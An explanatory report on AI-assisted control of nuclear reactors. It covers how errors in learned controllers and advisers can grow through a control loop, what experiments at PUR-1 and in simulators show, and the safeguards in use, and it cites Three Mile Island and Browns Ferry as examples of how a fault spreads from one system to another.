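# AI-assisted control of nuclear facilities: how errors spread and whether operators' skills and safety culture erode

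## How nuclear plants are controlled and where AI is used

AI-assisted control of nuclear facilities means using software trained on data to help run a reactor, either by adjusting equipment or by advising operators. As of late 2026, it is still mostly a research subject. Nuclear plants already use AI to search documents and analyse maintenance data, but conventional equipment and licensed operators run the reactors. Safety specialists are asking what could go wrong as AI becomes more involved in control, and their arguments depend on how plants divide the work of control today.

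### Control, protection and operators

A power reactor produces heat from a chain reaction in its fuel, and most plants use that heat to make steam for a turbine. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them in slows the reaction and pulling them out lets it speed up. The danger continues after the reaction stops, because the fuel keeps giving off heat for a long time and the plant has to keep cooling it.

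The control system keeps the plant at its intended power, temperature, pressure and water level during normal operation. Much of it consists of small feedback controllers. To hold the water level in a tank, a controller compares the measured level with the target and moves a valve according to how large the gap is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Engineers call this a PID controller, after the proportional, integral and derivative terms in its formula.

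The protection system has a narrower job than the control system. When a measurement passes a set limit, the protection system starts emergency cooling or trips the reactor, without waiting for approval. A trip, or scram, rapidly shuts down the chain reaction. Designers keep the two systems' equipment separate so that a fault in one does not disable the other. The US design criteria for power reactors, reprinted by CustomsMobile, include one criterion on the protection system's independence and another on its separation from the control system.

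Licensed operators in the control room monitor both. They follow written procedures, start and stop equipment, and can order a trip themselves. They also have to handle events that the designers did not foresee.

This arrangement is part of a wider principle called defence in depth, which uses several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to a release of radioactive material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, assesses plants against five levels, described in its *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024). Roughly, a plant should avoid disturbances through sound design and operation, correct those that occur, contain the accidents its designers planned for, limit the damage from worse ones, and have an off-site emergency response ready. The layers must also compensate for human failures, and IAEA's *Application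 of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) lists organisational and behavioural failures alongside equipment failures. An operator who notices a wrong reading is therefore part of the defence, and a loss of operators' skill would weaken it much as worn equipment would.

### Fixed rules, learned behaviour and language models

Nuclear plants have relied on automation for decades, but not all of it is AI. In their joint paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) define AI as technologies that learn from data or experience to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. Developers train such a system on one set of data and use independent data to test whether it performs as expected.

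In a footnote to the same paper, the regulators distinguish automation from autonomy. Automation carries out a specific task according to rules written in advance, and their example is the reactor protection system. Autonomy is the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated, which for an AI-enabled system includes compensating for failures without outside help. They add that a system can have autonomy without AI, and that many uses of AI only assist a human decision.

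How software came by its behaviour is a separate question from how much it does on its own. A protection system acts entirely on its own, but its behaviour is not learned, so an engineer can write its rule on a page and test the equipment against it. Another program might learn to estimate fuel temperature but only show the number on a screen. The hard cases for nuclear safety are programs that have learned their behaviour and can also act on it, because nobody wrote the rule down and engineers must infer it from tests.

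*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) distinguishes machine-learning algorithms from large language models. The paper comes from the Halden project in Norway, which studies people and technology in process control. A machine-learning algorithm might be a controller, which moves a valve or a rod, or an estimator, which calculates a quantity such as the remaining margin to a limit. Engineers can to some extent confirm that the algorithm gives the same output for the same input, so they can treat it much like ordinary software. A large language model is trained on text and answers in ordinary language, and it can state falsehoods fluently.

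Bye writes that AI engineers may be pleased with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. A 6% error rate is 60,000 times as high. Bye does not say whether the nuclear figure is per hour or per use, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale, but it explains why hardly anyone proposes to connect a language model directly to a reactor's controls. Even a repeatable algorithm can give the same wrong answer every time in conditions that its testers left out.

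### Bye's map of the control loop

How much an AI system's mistakes matter depends on where in the plant it is used. Bye defines the control loop as the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time, human operators included, and maps it from the inside out.

The inner controller, such as the one that holds a tank's level, is at the centre. Bye describes an example from the chemical industry, presented at a US regulatory conference in 2024, in which a machine-learning agent took over a tank that a PID controller could not handle and, once trained, worked perfectly. Before a nuclear plant accepted a similar agent, Bye would first want it confined to few inputs, few outputs and one intended use, so that engineers could test it for that use. Confinement and testing help answer two of the three questions that define nuclear risk, which are what can go wrong and how likely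 it is. Back-up safety systems deal with the third, what the consequences would be.

Those back-up systems form the safety loop, which handles emergency shutdown. Engineers traditionally secure it by using different kinds of equipment for the same task, keeping analogue back-ups and applying formal mathematical methods. Because the industry has been wary even of ordinary digital equipment here, Bye does not think the field is ready for AI. A plant might still use AI safely, even though the AI itself is not safe, if a conventional system runs in parallel and the safety case depends only on that system.

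The next ring contains the operators. AI here could filter alarms when a disturbance sets off hundreds at once, suggest a diagnosis, or carry out parts of a procedure. It could also bypass the control room and run the process itself, with operators able to interrupt. Bye expects ordinary industrial plants to keep needing some human oversight, and can imagine full autonomy only where the worst case is tolerable, such as a remote underground plant or the moon. It is unclear what such oversight requires, and Bye asks whether it is possible "without human insight."

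Maintenance, design, and reviews of past events are offline work, outside the loop. The Halden project was already using early machine learning in the 1990s to check sensor signals and instrument calibration. The users of offline tools are mostly engineers with time to examine an answer, and regulation is lighter. But offline work can still affect plant operation in two ways. Poor maintenance or design can leave a latent failure, a fault that stays hidden until the plant needs the part. And a tool built for searching old event reports becomes part of the loop as soon as someone uses it to advise operators during a live disturbance. Bye would then hold it to the stricter requirements for control-room systems.

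Bye's map sorts applications and is not based on measurements. Still, the test it provides, who uses the output and how soon that output can change the state of the plant, is better than a supplier's label.

### Five levels of automation

Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), engineers at the consultancy Mott MacDonald, describe a second scale in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*. It has five levels, which measure how the work is split between person and machine.

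| Level | Who controls the process | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | The human | Monitors, decides and acts |
| 2. Basic automation | The human, with alarms, displays and trend analysis | Remains the main decision-maker |
| 3. Intermediate automation | Human and machine together | Can override, and steps in at defined triggers such as a lost safety margin or an automation fault |
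| 4. High automation | The machine | Supervises constantly and steps in during an emergency or at the machine's request |
| 5. Full automation | The machine alone | Makes only strategic decisions, for instance about maintenance |

The operator and the machine share control only at levels 3 and 4, so those are the levels where a handover, the passing of control from one to the other, can go wrong. Mascherona and colleagues leave level 5 out of their analysis because they assume that every reasonably practical nuclear design will keep a human involved. They wrote in 2025 that no plant yet let a machine share or take over control of a hazardous process such as the chain reaction.

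The scale fits single functions better than whole plants, because in the same plant a protection system trips the reactor without a human decision while operators start a pump by hand. A high level on the scale also doesn't imply AI, since a machine that follows fixed rules can run a process under supervision too.

### What plants use in late 2026

Most of the AI now in American plants consists of offline language models. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported in October 2026 that AI had been offered for use at nearly all of the 94 US reactors during the year and accepted at most of them, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Paperwork explains much of the demand. Plants must document their response to every problem, from a cracked pavement to a fault in the reactor, and the staff who remember how colleagues solved similar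 problems are retiring.

The broadest offering is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched in August 2026 with several industry bodies. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two parts. One uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The other finds records of relevant past events by meaning instead of keyword and lets the user ask follow-up questions about them. Atomic Canyon trained the search models on more than 53 million pages of data from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Early users, including Constellation Energy, which has 21 reactors, piloted NIVA for six months.

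NIVA searches knowledge shared across the nuclear industry. Neutron, a related Atomic Canyon product, works with an individual plant's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. The company installed it in 2024 at Diablo Canyon in California. According to World Nuclear News, this was the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, which would bring its tools closer to decisions about equipment.

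Other tools work on plant data. EPRI Journal (2025), the magazine of an American electricity research institute, covers the use of AI to analyse ultrasonic inspections of the openings in a reactor's lid for the control-rod tubes. Nuclear News' *ANS Winter Conference* notes an IAEA award for ThermalLimits.ai, a machine-learning model that Blue Wave AI Labs developed with Constellation and Southern Nuclear. It forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits. The model doesn't move any equipment, so its forecasts are useful only if someone acts on them.

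Extracts from IEEE Spectrum on Slashdot describe the language models of Atomic Canyon and its competitor Nuclearn as overseen by humans and kept well away from plant operations. That description fits document search, but it fits less well with Equipment AI, a product that Nuclearn (2026) announced in July. Equipment AI combines live sensor data with work orders, operator logs and procedures to help staff diagnose equipment problems and manage alarms in real time. The company says that several plants already use it and respond to alarms faster, though it gives no figures. Its users are engineers, which places the tool outside the control loop on Bye's map, but advice that arrives within minutes of an alarm is close to being part of that loop. Nuclearn also sells a tool for condition reports, which are workers' written records of defects.

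Direct control by AI exists only in experiments. The best-documented American ones are at PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana that produces about as much power as ten microwave ovens use. According to Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*, staff replaced the reactor's analogue controls in 2019, and it remains the only all-digital reactor with an NRC licence. In 2023 researchers completed a digital twin, a simulation that takes in live measurements from the reactor and predicts its behaviour. The university wants to use PUR-1 as a test bed for small future reactors, which might one day be run several at a time from a single distant control room to save money. Chatzidakis (2026), whose laboratory at Purdue leads the work, says one current project aims to validate "semi-autonomous control" by experiment.

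Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) reports that a team in Idaho, for the first time, adjusted PUR-1's power in real time through an auxiliary control rod, with nobody at the reactor moving a rod by hand. The team began with an ordinary digital control loop, then added a reinforcement-learning model, which learns by trial and error which actions score best. The task was only to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the power steady. The reactor's own safety controls could override the system throughout.

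The demonstration showed a machine controlling a chain reaction on a very small scale, something Mascherona and colleagues had not yet seen a year earlier. It also followed the pattern Bye recommends, with a confined controller inside a conventional safety loop. It is unclear how much the demonstration proves about power plants. PUR-1 contains a tiny fraction of a power reactor's energy, and NRC guidance accepts that most non-power facilities can pose an acceptably small risk even without separating the protection system from other systems, an allowance that does not extend to power plants.

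### How much control people expect to hand over

The suppliers of today's AI tools say they don't want to run reactors. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, said in Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that AI should help workers do more and never replace them. He also told IEEE Spectrum, as reported in Chinese in IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, that machines should not make decisions that could affect operations, and that people will take part in running plants for a very long time. Atomic Canyon has good commercial reasons to say this because it sells to cautious utilities, but the IAEA's position is similar. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said at the agency's first AI symposium in December 2025 that AI "still needs a human to make sure it is right", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*.

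Some American officials want to go much further. In a slide shown at the same symposium, Rian Bahran, the US Department of Energy's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, envisaged less than five percent "human intervention during normal operations", according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. The French trade publication Techniques de l'Ingénieur later presented the figure as the human share in running a plant generally, but the slide's wording excludes accidents. 404 Media doesn't say what the percentage measures. Bahran's spoken remarks were milder, describing AI that spots small deviations early and recommends action. His promise to keep "humans in the loop" was about software for designing reactors.

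POWER (2026) reports that Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker Nvidia are working on PROMETHEUS, a planned demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told 404 Media that the slides showed a concerted effort to move away from human involvement, which she called unheard of in other safety-critical fields.

Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who has worked with the IAEA and the NRC, attended Bahran's talk. She told 404 Media that she worries about serious accidents that begin with "small mistakes made by AI systems that cascade", and about people "losing the know-how and safety culture to act as required". Safety culture here means the shared values and habits that put safety first in an organisation's daily work. Evidence can help to answer whether a small AI error can get past the control system, the protection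 system and the operators and grow into a serious accident, and whether reliance on automation erodes the skills and habits that people would need to stop it.

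## How errors arise and grow in an AI-assisted control loop

In a control loop, sensors measure the plant, software estimates quantities that the sensors cannot measure directly, a controller or an adviser chooses an action, and an actuator such as a valve or a rod drive carries it out. The plant responds, and the cycle repeats with new measurements. An error anywhere in the cycle alters the next measurements, so it can return to the step where it began. Each cycle can shrink or amplify the error, and a small AI mistake becomes a large one if the loop keeps amplifying it.

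### Where errors enter the loop

A drifting sensor is harder to catch than a broken one that reads zero, because its readings move away from the true value gradually and look reasonable throughout. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes missing values, outliers and calibration drift in operating data from PUR-1, the Purdue research reactor. The ultrasonic sensor that tracks the reactor's auxiliary rod also picked up echoes from nearby objects. The team moved the sensor and averaged its readings over time, which smooths out noise but slightly delays the signal.

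The readings then go to the estimator. If it has learned from data, it is dependable only near the conditions in that data. PUR-1's digital twin contains a neural network that uses rod positions to map the neutrons inside the core. On average, the network differed by 3.6% from the physics simulation that supplied its training data. The simulation differed by 6.75% from gold-foil measurements in the reactor, and the network differed from the foil measurements by 17.8%. The foils sat at the boundary of the core, and the network was weakest near the control rods and the edges of the mapped region, which may explain part of the gap. Still, checking the network only against its own simulator would have made it seem several times more accurate than it was.

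A model can also lose accuracy without anyone making a mistake, because the plant changes after the training data are collected. Refuelling replaces part of the core, which changes the effect of a given rod movement. Pumps wear, and deposits build up in heat exchangers. Engineers call the resulting loss of accuracy model drift. The whole digital twin of PUR-1, run through two cycles from shutdown to 65% power and back, predicted the reactor's power with an average error of 9.2%. Theos and colleagues attributed this mainly to inaccurate curves for the effect of each rod and to errors passed from one part of the software to the next. The result still met their design goal of more than 90% accuracy.

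They recommend checking such models regularly against new data and retraining them when necessary. But if a sensor has drifted since the last training, the retrained model will treat the drifted readings as normal.

The next step in the loop is choosing an action. A controller can choose badly even with perfect data, and so can a person who relies on a language model for advice. PUR-1's twin includes a language model that answers questions from operator logs, technical specifications and live measurements. It shows the passages it used beside each answer, which helps operators check for false answers that may look normal. *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) cites benchmarks in which researchers changed the numbers in a physics problem and the models often answered with typical real-world values. Newer models are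 much stronger, so those failure rates are out of date. But the pattern would be a problem in a control room, because a model with this fault would give a pump's usual pressure even when the actual pressure was abnormal.

Finally, the actuator may stick, move less than commanded, or receive the command late. PUR-1's software has one second for each cycle. Encrypted communication took 390 milliseconds on average, leaving 610 for everything else. The network calculated its map of the neutrons in time, but drawing the three-dimensional picture sometimes took too long. When it did, an operator could see an older state of the reactor than the software was using. The loop covered a much greater distance in the July 2026 demonstration, when Idaho National Laboratory linked computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia to the reactor in Indiana.

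### Whether an error dies out or grows

The simplest model of growth follows a single error, e, from one pass round the loop to the next:

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + b

Here b is the new error added on each pass, and a is the share of the old error left after the plant and the controller have responded. When a is below 1, the error settles at b/(1 − a). When a is 1, the error grows by b on every pass. When a is above 1, each pass also amplifies the old error, so the total grows faster and faster.

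The table takes b = 0.5% and starts from no error at all.

| Share of error that remains (a) | After 10 passes | After 50 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1.00 | 5.0% | 25% | 50% |
| 1.02 | 5.5% | 42% | 156% |

After ten passes the three loops look much alike, so a short test could easily miss the difference. After fifty, the first has settled at 5% and the last has passed 40%. PUR-1's loop updates every second, so it completes fifty passes in less than a minute.

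The example assumes that b always pushes in the same direction, as a drifting sensor or a biased model would. Random noise does less harm because its ups and downs partly cancel. With a = 0.9, independent noise of typical size 0.5% leaves a typical error of about 1.1%, while a steady bias of the same size leaves 5%. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulation study of a small reactor controlled by rotating drums, found that learned controllers kept lower errors than a conventional PID controller as noise in the power readings increased. The noise was as likely to be high as low, so the test doesn't show how the same controllers would perform with a sensor that always read low.

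A real plant has many linked variables, and the value of a changes with the operating conditions. Errors also stop growing at physical limits, such as when a valve is fully open. None of the reactor experiments described below reports a value for a. The formula still helps clarify what an experiment measured, because a developer can make b very small through training and still have a loop whose a is too large.

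### How temperature feedback helps, and where it doesn't

In most power reactors, negative temperature feedback limits power errors. If a controller pulls a control rod out too far, power rises and the fuel heats up. Uranium-238, which makes up most of the fuel, captures more neutrons without splitting when it is hotter. In a water-cooled reactor, the water also expands, and less dense water is worse at slowing neutrons to the speeds at which they split uranium easily. Both effects weaken the chain reaction, so power levels off. This feedback needs no sensor or software, and it helps keep a below 1 in the formula.

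But the feedback only limits the error, and a controller can work against it. If the power sensor reads too low, the controller keeps pulling rods until the reading reaches the target. The feedback makes each movement less effective, so the controller moves the rods further.

The same physics can also raise power. If a faulty controller sends too much cold feedwater to the steam generators, the water returning to the core is colder and therefore denser, which speeds up the chain reaction.

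Part of the fuel may run too hot even when the reactor's total power is nearly steady. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up and disappears over hours, and this can shift power between the top and bottom of the core.

Some errors do not involve the chain reaction. If slightly more water flows into a tank than out of it, the level rises for as long as the mismatch lasts, as in the a = 1 row of the table. After a reactor trip, the chain reaction has stopped but the fuel still produces heat, and a higher fuel temperature does not reduce that heat production. If an AI mismanaged the cooling then, temperature feedback would not counteract the error.

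PUR-1 produces too little heat for researchers to study how a learned controller would interact with the strong feedback of a power reactor. During a five-hour experiment cited by Theos and colleagues, the water near the surface of its pool warmed by only about 0.2°C an hour.

### Why copying an expert can compound errors

Some learned controllers copy an expert, either a human operator or a slower program. Engineers record what the expert did in many situations and train the software to do the same. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed why the copy can do far worse in use than in testing. The copy's actions change the plant, and so the situations it faces next.

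Suppose the copy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, measured in situations that the expert would reach. One mistake can take the plant to a state that the expert never visited, where the copy has had no training. In the worst case, the copy then makes a mistake at every remaining step. A run of T steps has T chances for a first mistake, and each can lead to up to T mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε. With one mistake in 1,000 steps and a run of 100 steps, that upper limit is 10, compared with an expected 0.1 if mistakes had no after-effects. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises the limit to 40.

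This is an upper limit, and it assumes that the copy never recovers from a mistake. In many systems it does, either because the plant settles by itself or because the training data includes recoveries. Engineers can also add recoveries with a method called DAgger, in which they let the copy run, ask the expert what it would have done in the states the copy reached, and train again on the enlarged data. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) shows that this reduces the growth from T² to something proportional to T if the expert could recover from a mistake with limited loss of performance. A rod a few steps out of place meets that condition, but an unnecessary reactor trip does not, because it ends the run. Without such a condition, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), asking the expert brings no improvement in the worst case.

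Control rods and valves add a difficulty because they can move by any amount. Ross and Bagnell count each action as right or wrong, which suits a choice between fixed options, but a copied valve position is nearly always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that in this setting the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the system would settle when left alone.

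Their proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the recorded demonstrations. Each is stable by itself and remains stable under its own expert's control, but the right corrections for one destabilise the other. A learner that imitates the expert closely will therefore destabilise one of them. In the formula, *a* is below 1 for the plant alone, and the copied controller pushes it above 1. In one of their simulations, sending no commands eventually worked better than any of the learned controllers.

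The theorem applies to fairly simple, smooth controllers whose designers do not know the system's physics. The problem also disappears if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states. Reactor engineers know their physics well and can generate as many simulated demonstrations as they like, so a nuclear plant should be some way from the worst case, though experiments would have to show how far.

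### Experiments in simulators

The most informative test of an imitating controller comes from the French reactor builder Framatome and Université Paris-Saclay. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) used a simulator of a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor. Their controller had to follow changing electricity demand by injecting boron, which absorbs neutrons, or diluting it. The expert it imitated was a conventional optimiser that predicts the core's behaviour 30 minutes ahead and looks for the best injection. A safety limit required the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core to stay within five percentage points of its target throughout.

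The team trained four versions on about 80,000 examples from 260 simulated runs of 48 hours each, and then added 100 runs with DAgger. In 1,000 new runs, all four versions gave commands within 1% of the expert's on average. Yet they broke the safety limit in 2.2% to 7.8% of the runs, mostly by small amounts. The version whose commands were closest to the expert's broke it in 4.7% of runs, while a slightly less accurate one broke it least often, in 2.2%. In one failure, demand had been rising and was suddenly ordered down, and the controller allowed the balance to exceed the limit.

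Beja-Battais and colleagues then used the same learned controllers to supply a first guess, which the optimiser improved and checked against the limit. Three of the four versions now completed every run within the limit, and the fourth did so in 99.6% of runs. Used this way, the learned controller saved about 15% of the computing time, whereas on its own it had made the simulations about 17 times faster. The demand patterns in the test and the training data came from the same generator, so even the failures occurred under familiar conditions. The study did not test a refuelled or ageing core.

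Lee and colleagues tested a small language model that writes control rod commands. Given a starting power and a target power, the model produced six numbers specifying where two banks of rods should move, when and how fast. A simulator of a pressurised water reactor then calculated the final power. The team trained three versions of the model on different amounts of simulated data and ran each version 2,000 times.

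| Training examples | Final power within 1% of target | Within 5% | Runs that missed by more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 771 |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 89 |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 0 |

For comparison, a simple rule that moved the rods in proportion to the desired change came within 5% in 40.7% of runs, and a version with six separate settings did so in 75.8%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these are weak baselines by the standards of modern control engineering.

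The best model was less reliable at small power changes, which make up most of routine control. It always came within 5% of the target when the power had to change by more than 10%, but did so only 86% of the time for smaller changes. Commands that moved both rod banks at once succeeded in 23 of 75 attempts. The rods began every run in the same position. When the team trained another version on two starting positions, it came within 5% in 99.6% of runs from the usual position and 90.3% of runs from its mirror image, where the largest error was 21.2%.

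More data clearly made the model better at this task. But each run consisted of one command, with no new reading or correction afterwards, so the study measured something like b, the error in a single action, and could not measure a. It also included no faulty sensors. Lee and colleagues present the model as one possible component of a larger system of checks.

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem that Ross and Bagnell described, because the controller trains on the consequences of its own actions, but it depends on the simulator used for training. Researchers have used the method to heat up a simulated Westinghouse plant, bringing the coolant to operating temperature before the reactor produces significant power. Temperature feedback gives little protection in that phase, because the chain reaction does not heat the water. Another group paired a learned predictor with a PID controller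 in a simulation of China's Qinshan plant. After sudden power changes of 10% and 20%, the combination overshot slightly less than a PID controller alone.

Results can depend heavily on the learning algorithm. UNM-ISNPS, the University of New Mexico's Institute for Space and Nuclear Power Studies, trained controllers to start up a simulated sodium-cooled microreactor. One algorithm placed the control rods within 1.6% of their target positions, and within 0.7% after the team had installed the network in an industrial controller connected to the simulation. A second algorithm, A3C, failed, and UNM-ISNPS reported that its commands diverged to extreme rod positions. The Westinghouse heat-up work also used A3C, so an algorithm's success on one plant model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

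### Experiments on real equipment

Few learned controllers have been tested outside a simulator. *Deep Surrogate Models for Multi-dimensional Regression of Reactor Power* (Dave, Wilson and Sun, 2020) reports that safety requirements ruled out a trial of autonomous control on a critical reactor, meaning one that sustains its own chain reaction. Their group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead chose a graphite pile that cannot sustain one. That was sensible for a first trial, but any surge of neutrons in such a pile dies away by itself, so the pile can't show whether a controller would keep a growing error in check.

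PUR-1 sustains a chain reaction, which makes the 2026 experiments there a real advance, but the published numbers give little evidence of how well the reactor was controlled. Idaho National Laboratory gave no figures for the error that remained while its system held the power steady, and did not compare the ordinary control loop with the reinforcement-learning model. Chatzidakis lists tests with extra sensor noise and with a small false bias added to the readings, also without numbers. The 9.2% error that Theos and colleagues published is for the digital twin's predictions of the reactor's power, not for how well a controller held it. The twin can send commands only to the auxiliary rod, and data flows only outwards from the reactor's own control system.

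A fusion experiment provides better evidence of what happens when real equipment moves away from training conditions. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes a learned controller for a tokamak, a machine that confines very hot gas with magnetic fields. The team trained the controller in a simulation reconstructed from earlier experiments, then used it unchanged on the real machine. It worked, but it followed its target noticeably less well while the electric current in the gas was being reduced. Fission reactors have different physics, but they also pass through phases such as start-up, full power and shutdown, and a fixed controller may suit some phases better than others.

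The tokamak team used a simple method to partly correct for differences between the simulation and the machine. They added the integral term of a PID controller, which keeps adjusting the control signal until a steady offset is gone. This improved the learned controller's results in simulation, but it can only remove an offset that appears in the measurements.

### Limits, checks and fallback controllers

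Engineers can add safeguards to a learned controller without understanding its inner workings. An output limit caps commands at a set value. A rate limit restricts how quickly a command can change, so a single bad output cannot suddenly open a valve all the way. A range check rejects sensor readings that are physically impossible or outside the range of the controller's training data. If a check fails, the system can switch to a conventional controller.

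Some safeguards are designed to act before a limit is exceeded. *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022) describes a simulated 320-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt. When the operator's schedule called for a 40% drop in power, a supervisory program intervened to keep temperatures in the secondary cooling loop within their limits. The semi-autonomous system that Chatzidakis describes for PUR-1 is similar. Fixed rules first narrow the list of possible actions, and a learned model forecasts the result of each one left. The system then discards any action whose forecast breaks a safety limit and chooses the highest-scoring action that remains. This check will stop many bad commands, provided that the forecast is right. If a biased sensor supplies the starting point, the error passes through the forecast into the safety check.

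Another approach, used in PUR-1's twin, is to compare each measurement with a prediction and raise an alarm when the difference is too large to be chance. Theos and colleagues give the example of a threshold that 5% of normal readings would exceed. At one reading a second, that threshold alone would produce about three false alarms a minute, so they add a margin and can count alarms over time before treating them as a fault. Any step that reduces false alarms also lets larger or longer errors go undetected.

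A backup controller can take over from a faulty one only if the fault is detected. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* (2025) tested a design in which a PID controller stayed in charge and a learned program added a signal to help with fast power changes, of 9% to 15% a minute. The system coped well when the learned signal disappeared but less well when it froze at one value, although the PID controller kept the system stable and eventually returned it to a steady state. A frozen signal is also harder to recognize as a fault than a missing one, because it still looks like a command. Keeping the conventional controller running all the time, as this design does, therefore seems safer than waiting for an alarm to switch it on.

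The formula shows which errors get past these safeguards. Suppose a plant's checks react when an error exceeds 10%, or when it changes by more than 2% in one pass. With b = 0.5% and a = 1.02, the error crosses the 10% limit on the 17th pass. The rate check alone would not react until the error reached about 75%, because the error grows so gradually. With a = 0.9, the error settles at 5% and never triggers either check.

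Even this example overstates how well the checks work, because it assumes that they can measure the error. A power sensor might drift over several months until it reads two percentage points low. If the controller holds the reading at 100%, the true power is then 102%. Every rod movement along the way is small and slow, and the range check finds nothing because 100% is a normal reading. Switching to the fallback controller doesn't help either if it uses the same sensor.

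A second measurement based on different physics would reveal the drift, so operators of pressurised water reactors regularly compare the neutron detectors' readings with a calculation of the heat that the plant's water carries away. Until they make that comparison, the plant runs closer to its limits than its staff believe. The protection system would still trip the reactor at the correct power unless the cause of the drift had also affected its own sensors.

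## How a fault spreads from one plant system to another

A drifting power sensor does limited harm if the protection system has its own accurate sensors. The danger is greater when one fault weakens two layers of defence, or when a false reading leads people to turn off the equipment that would have contained the problem. Faults can spread through the pipes that connect the turbine to the reactor, through the data networks that connect controllers, or through a single maintenance decision that affects hundreds of parts. The best-documented cases involve no AI, but an AI error could spread in several of the same ways.

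### Three Mile Island: a wrong belief turned down the cooling

Three Mile Island 2 was a pressurised water reactor in Pennsylvania. One loop of water carried heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boiled water in a second loop, and the steam drove the turbine. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the second loop stopped, a failure the designers had planned for. The turbine shut down automatically, pressure rose in the first loop, a relief valve opened to let steam out, and the reactor shut down automatically a few seconds later.

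The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and a fault on the turbine side became a leak of reactor coolant. In the control room, the valve's indicator light went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. But the light indicated the electrical command sent to the valve, not its position. The drain pipe behind the valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the operators attributed the heat to that.

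After about two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically and injected water. The operators judged the amount of water in the reactor by the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's loop that keeps its pressure steady. The level was rising because water was flowing towards the open valve at the top of the tank while steam bubbles formed elsewhere in the loop. They had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the injection. The emergency pumps were working, but the fault had now spread to the safety system through the operators' misunderstanding of the plant's condition.

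More than two hours passed before someone closed a second valve behind the stuck one. About 40% of the fuel melted before cooling returned, according to *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory* (Hall, Miyake and colleagues, 2023). The reactor vessel and the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. Hall and colleagues attribute the accident to poor instrumentation compounded by human error. Afterwards, they write, US regulators required every plant to have a training simulator and to rehearse abnormal events on it.

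Like the indicator light and the pressuriser level, an AI adviser would sit between the plant and the people who can override its safety systems. It could report an open valve as closed because someone had commanded the valve to close, or because it is normally closed at that stage. Separate wiring would not stop the error from spreading, since the operators have authority over the systems on both sides. But a good diagnostic program might have identified the leak within minutes from the hot drain pipe and the falling pressure.

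### Browns Ferry: a data network stopped two pumps

On 19 August 2006, both recirculation pumps stopped at Browns Ferry 3, a boiling water reactor in Alabama. These pumps push water through the core, and each has an electronic drive that sets its speed. According to an NRC (2007) notice to plant owners, the controllers of both drives had stopped responding, and so had the controller of a system that purifies water from the condenser. The purification controller had two redundant units.

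All of these controllers used the same plant data network. On a basic network, many messages go to every device, and each device has to spend time reading them, even if they concern another machine. Too many messages can slow a device down or make it lock up. Site staff tested the drive controllers and found that the existing network could carry enough traffic to disable them, so a fault on the data network affected the flow of water through the core.

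The sudden loss of flow left the reactor's power high relative to the little water moving through it, a condition in which power can start to oscillate. The operators tripped the reactor manually, as the plant's procedures required. Only non-safety equipment had locked up, and a letter to Congress from NRC (2007) reports that power was at 40% at the time and that all safety systems worked as designed.

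Investigators could not determine where the traffic came from. The purification controller might have failed first and flooded the network, or another source might have overwhelmed all the controllers together. Information from the manufacturer suggested that the purification controller had more likely been overwhelmed by the traffic than caused it. Nearly a year later, the NRC told Congress that nobody had conclusively identified the source. The agency ruled out an outside attack, partly because the controllers had no remote access. The owner disconnected the pump drives from the network before restarting the reactor, and installed firewalls to limit the messages that could reach the vulnerable controllers.

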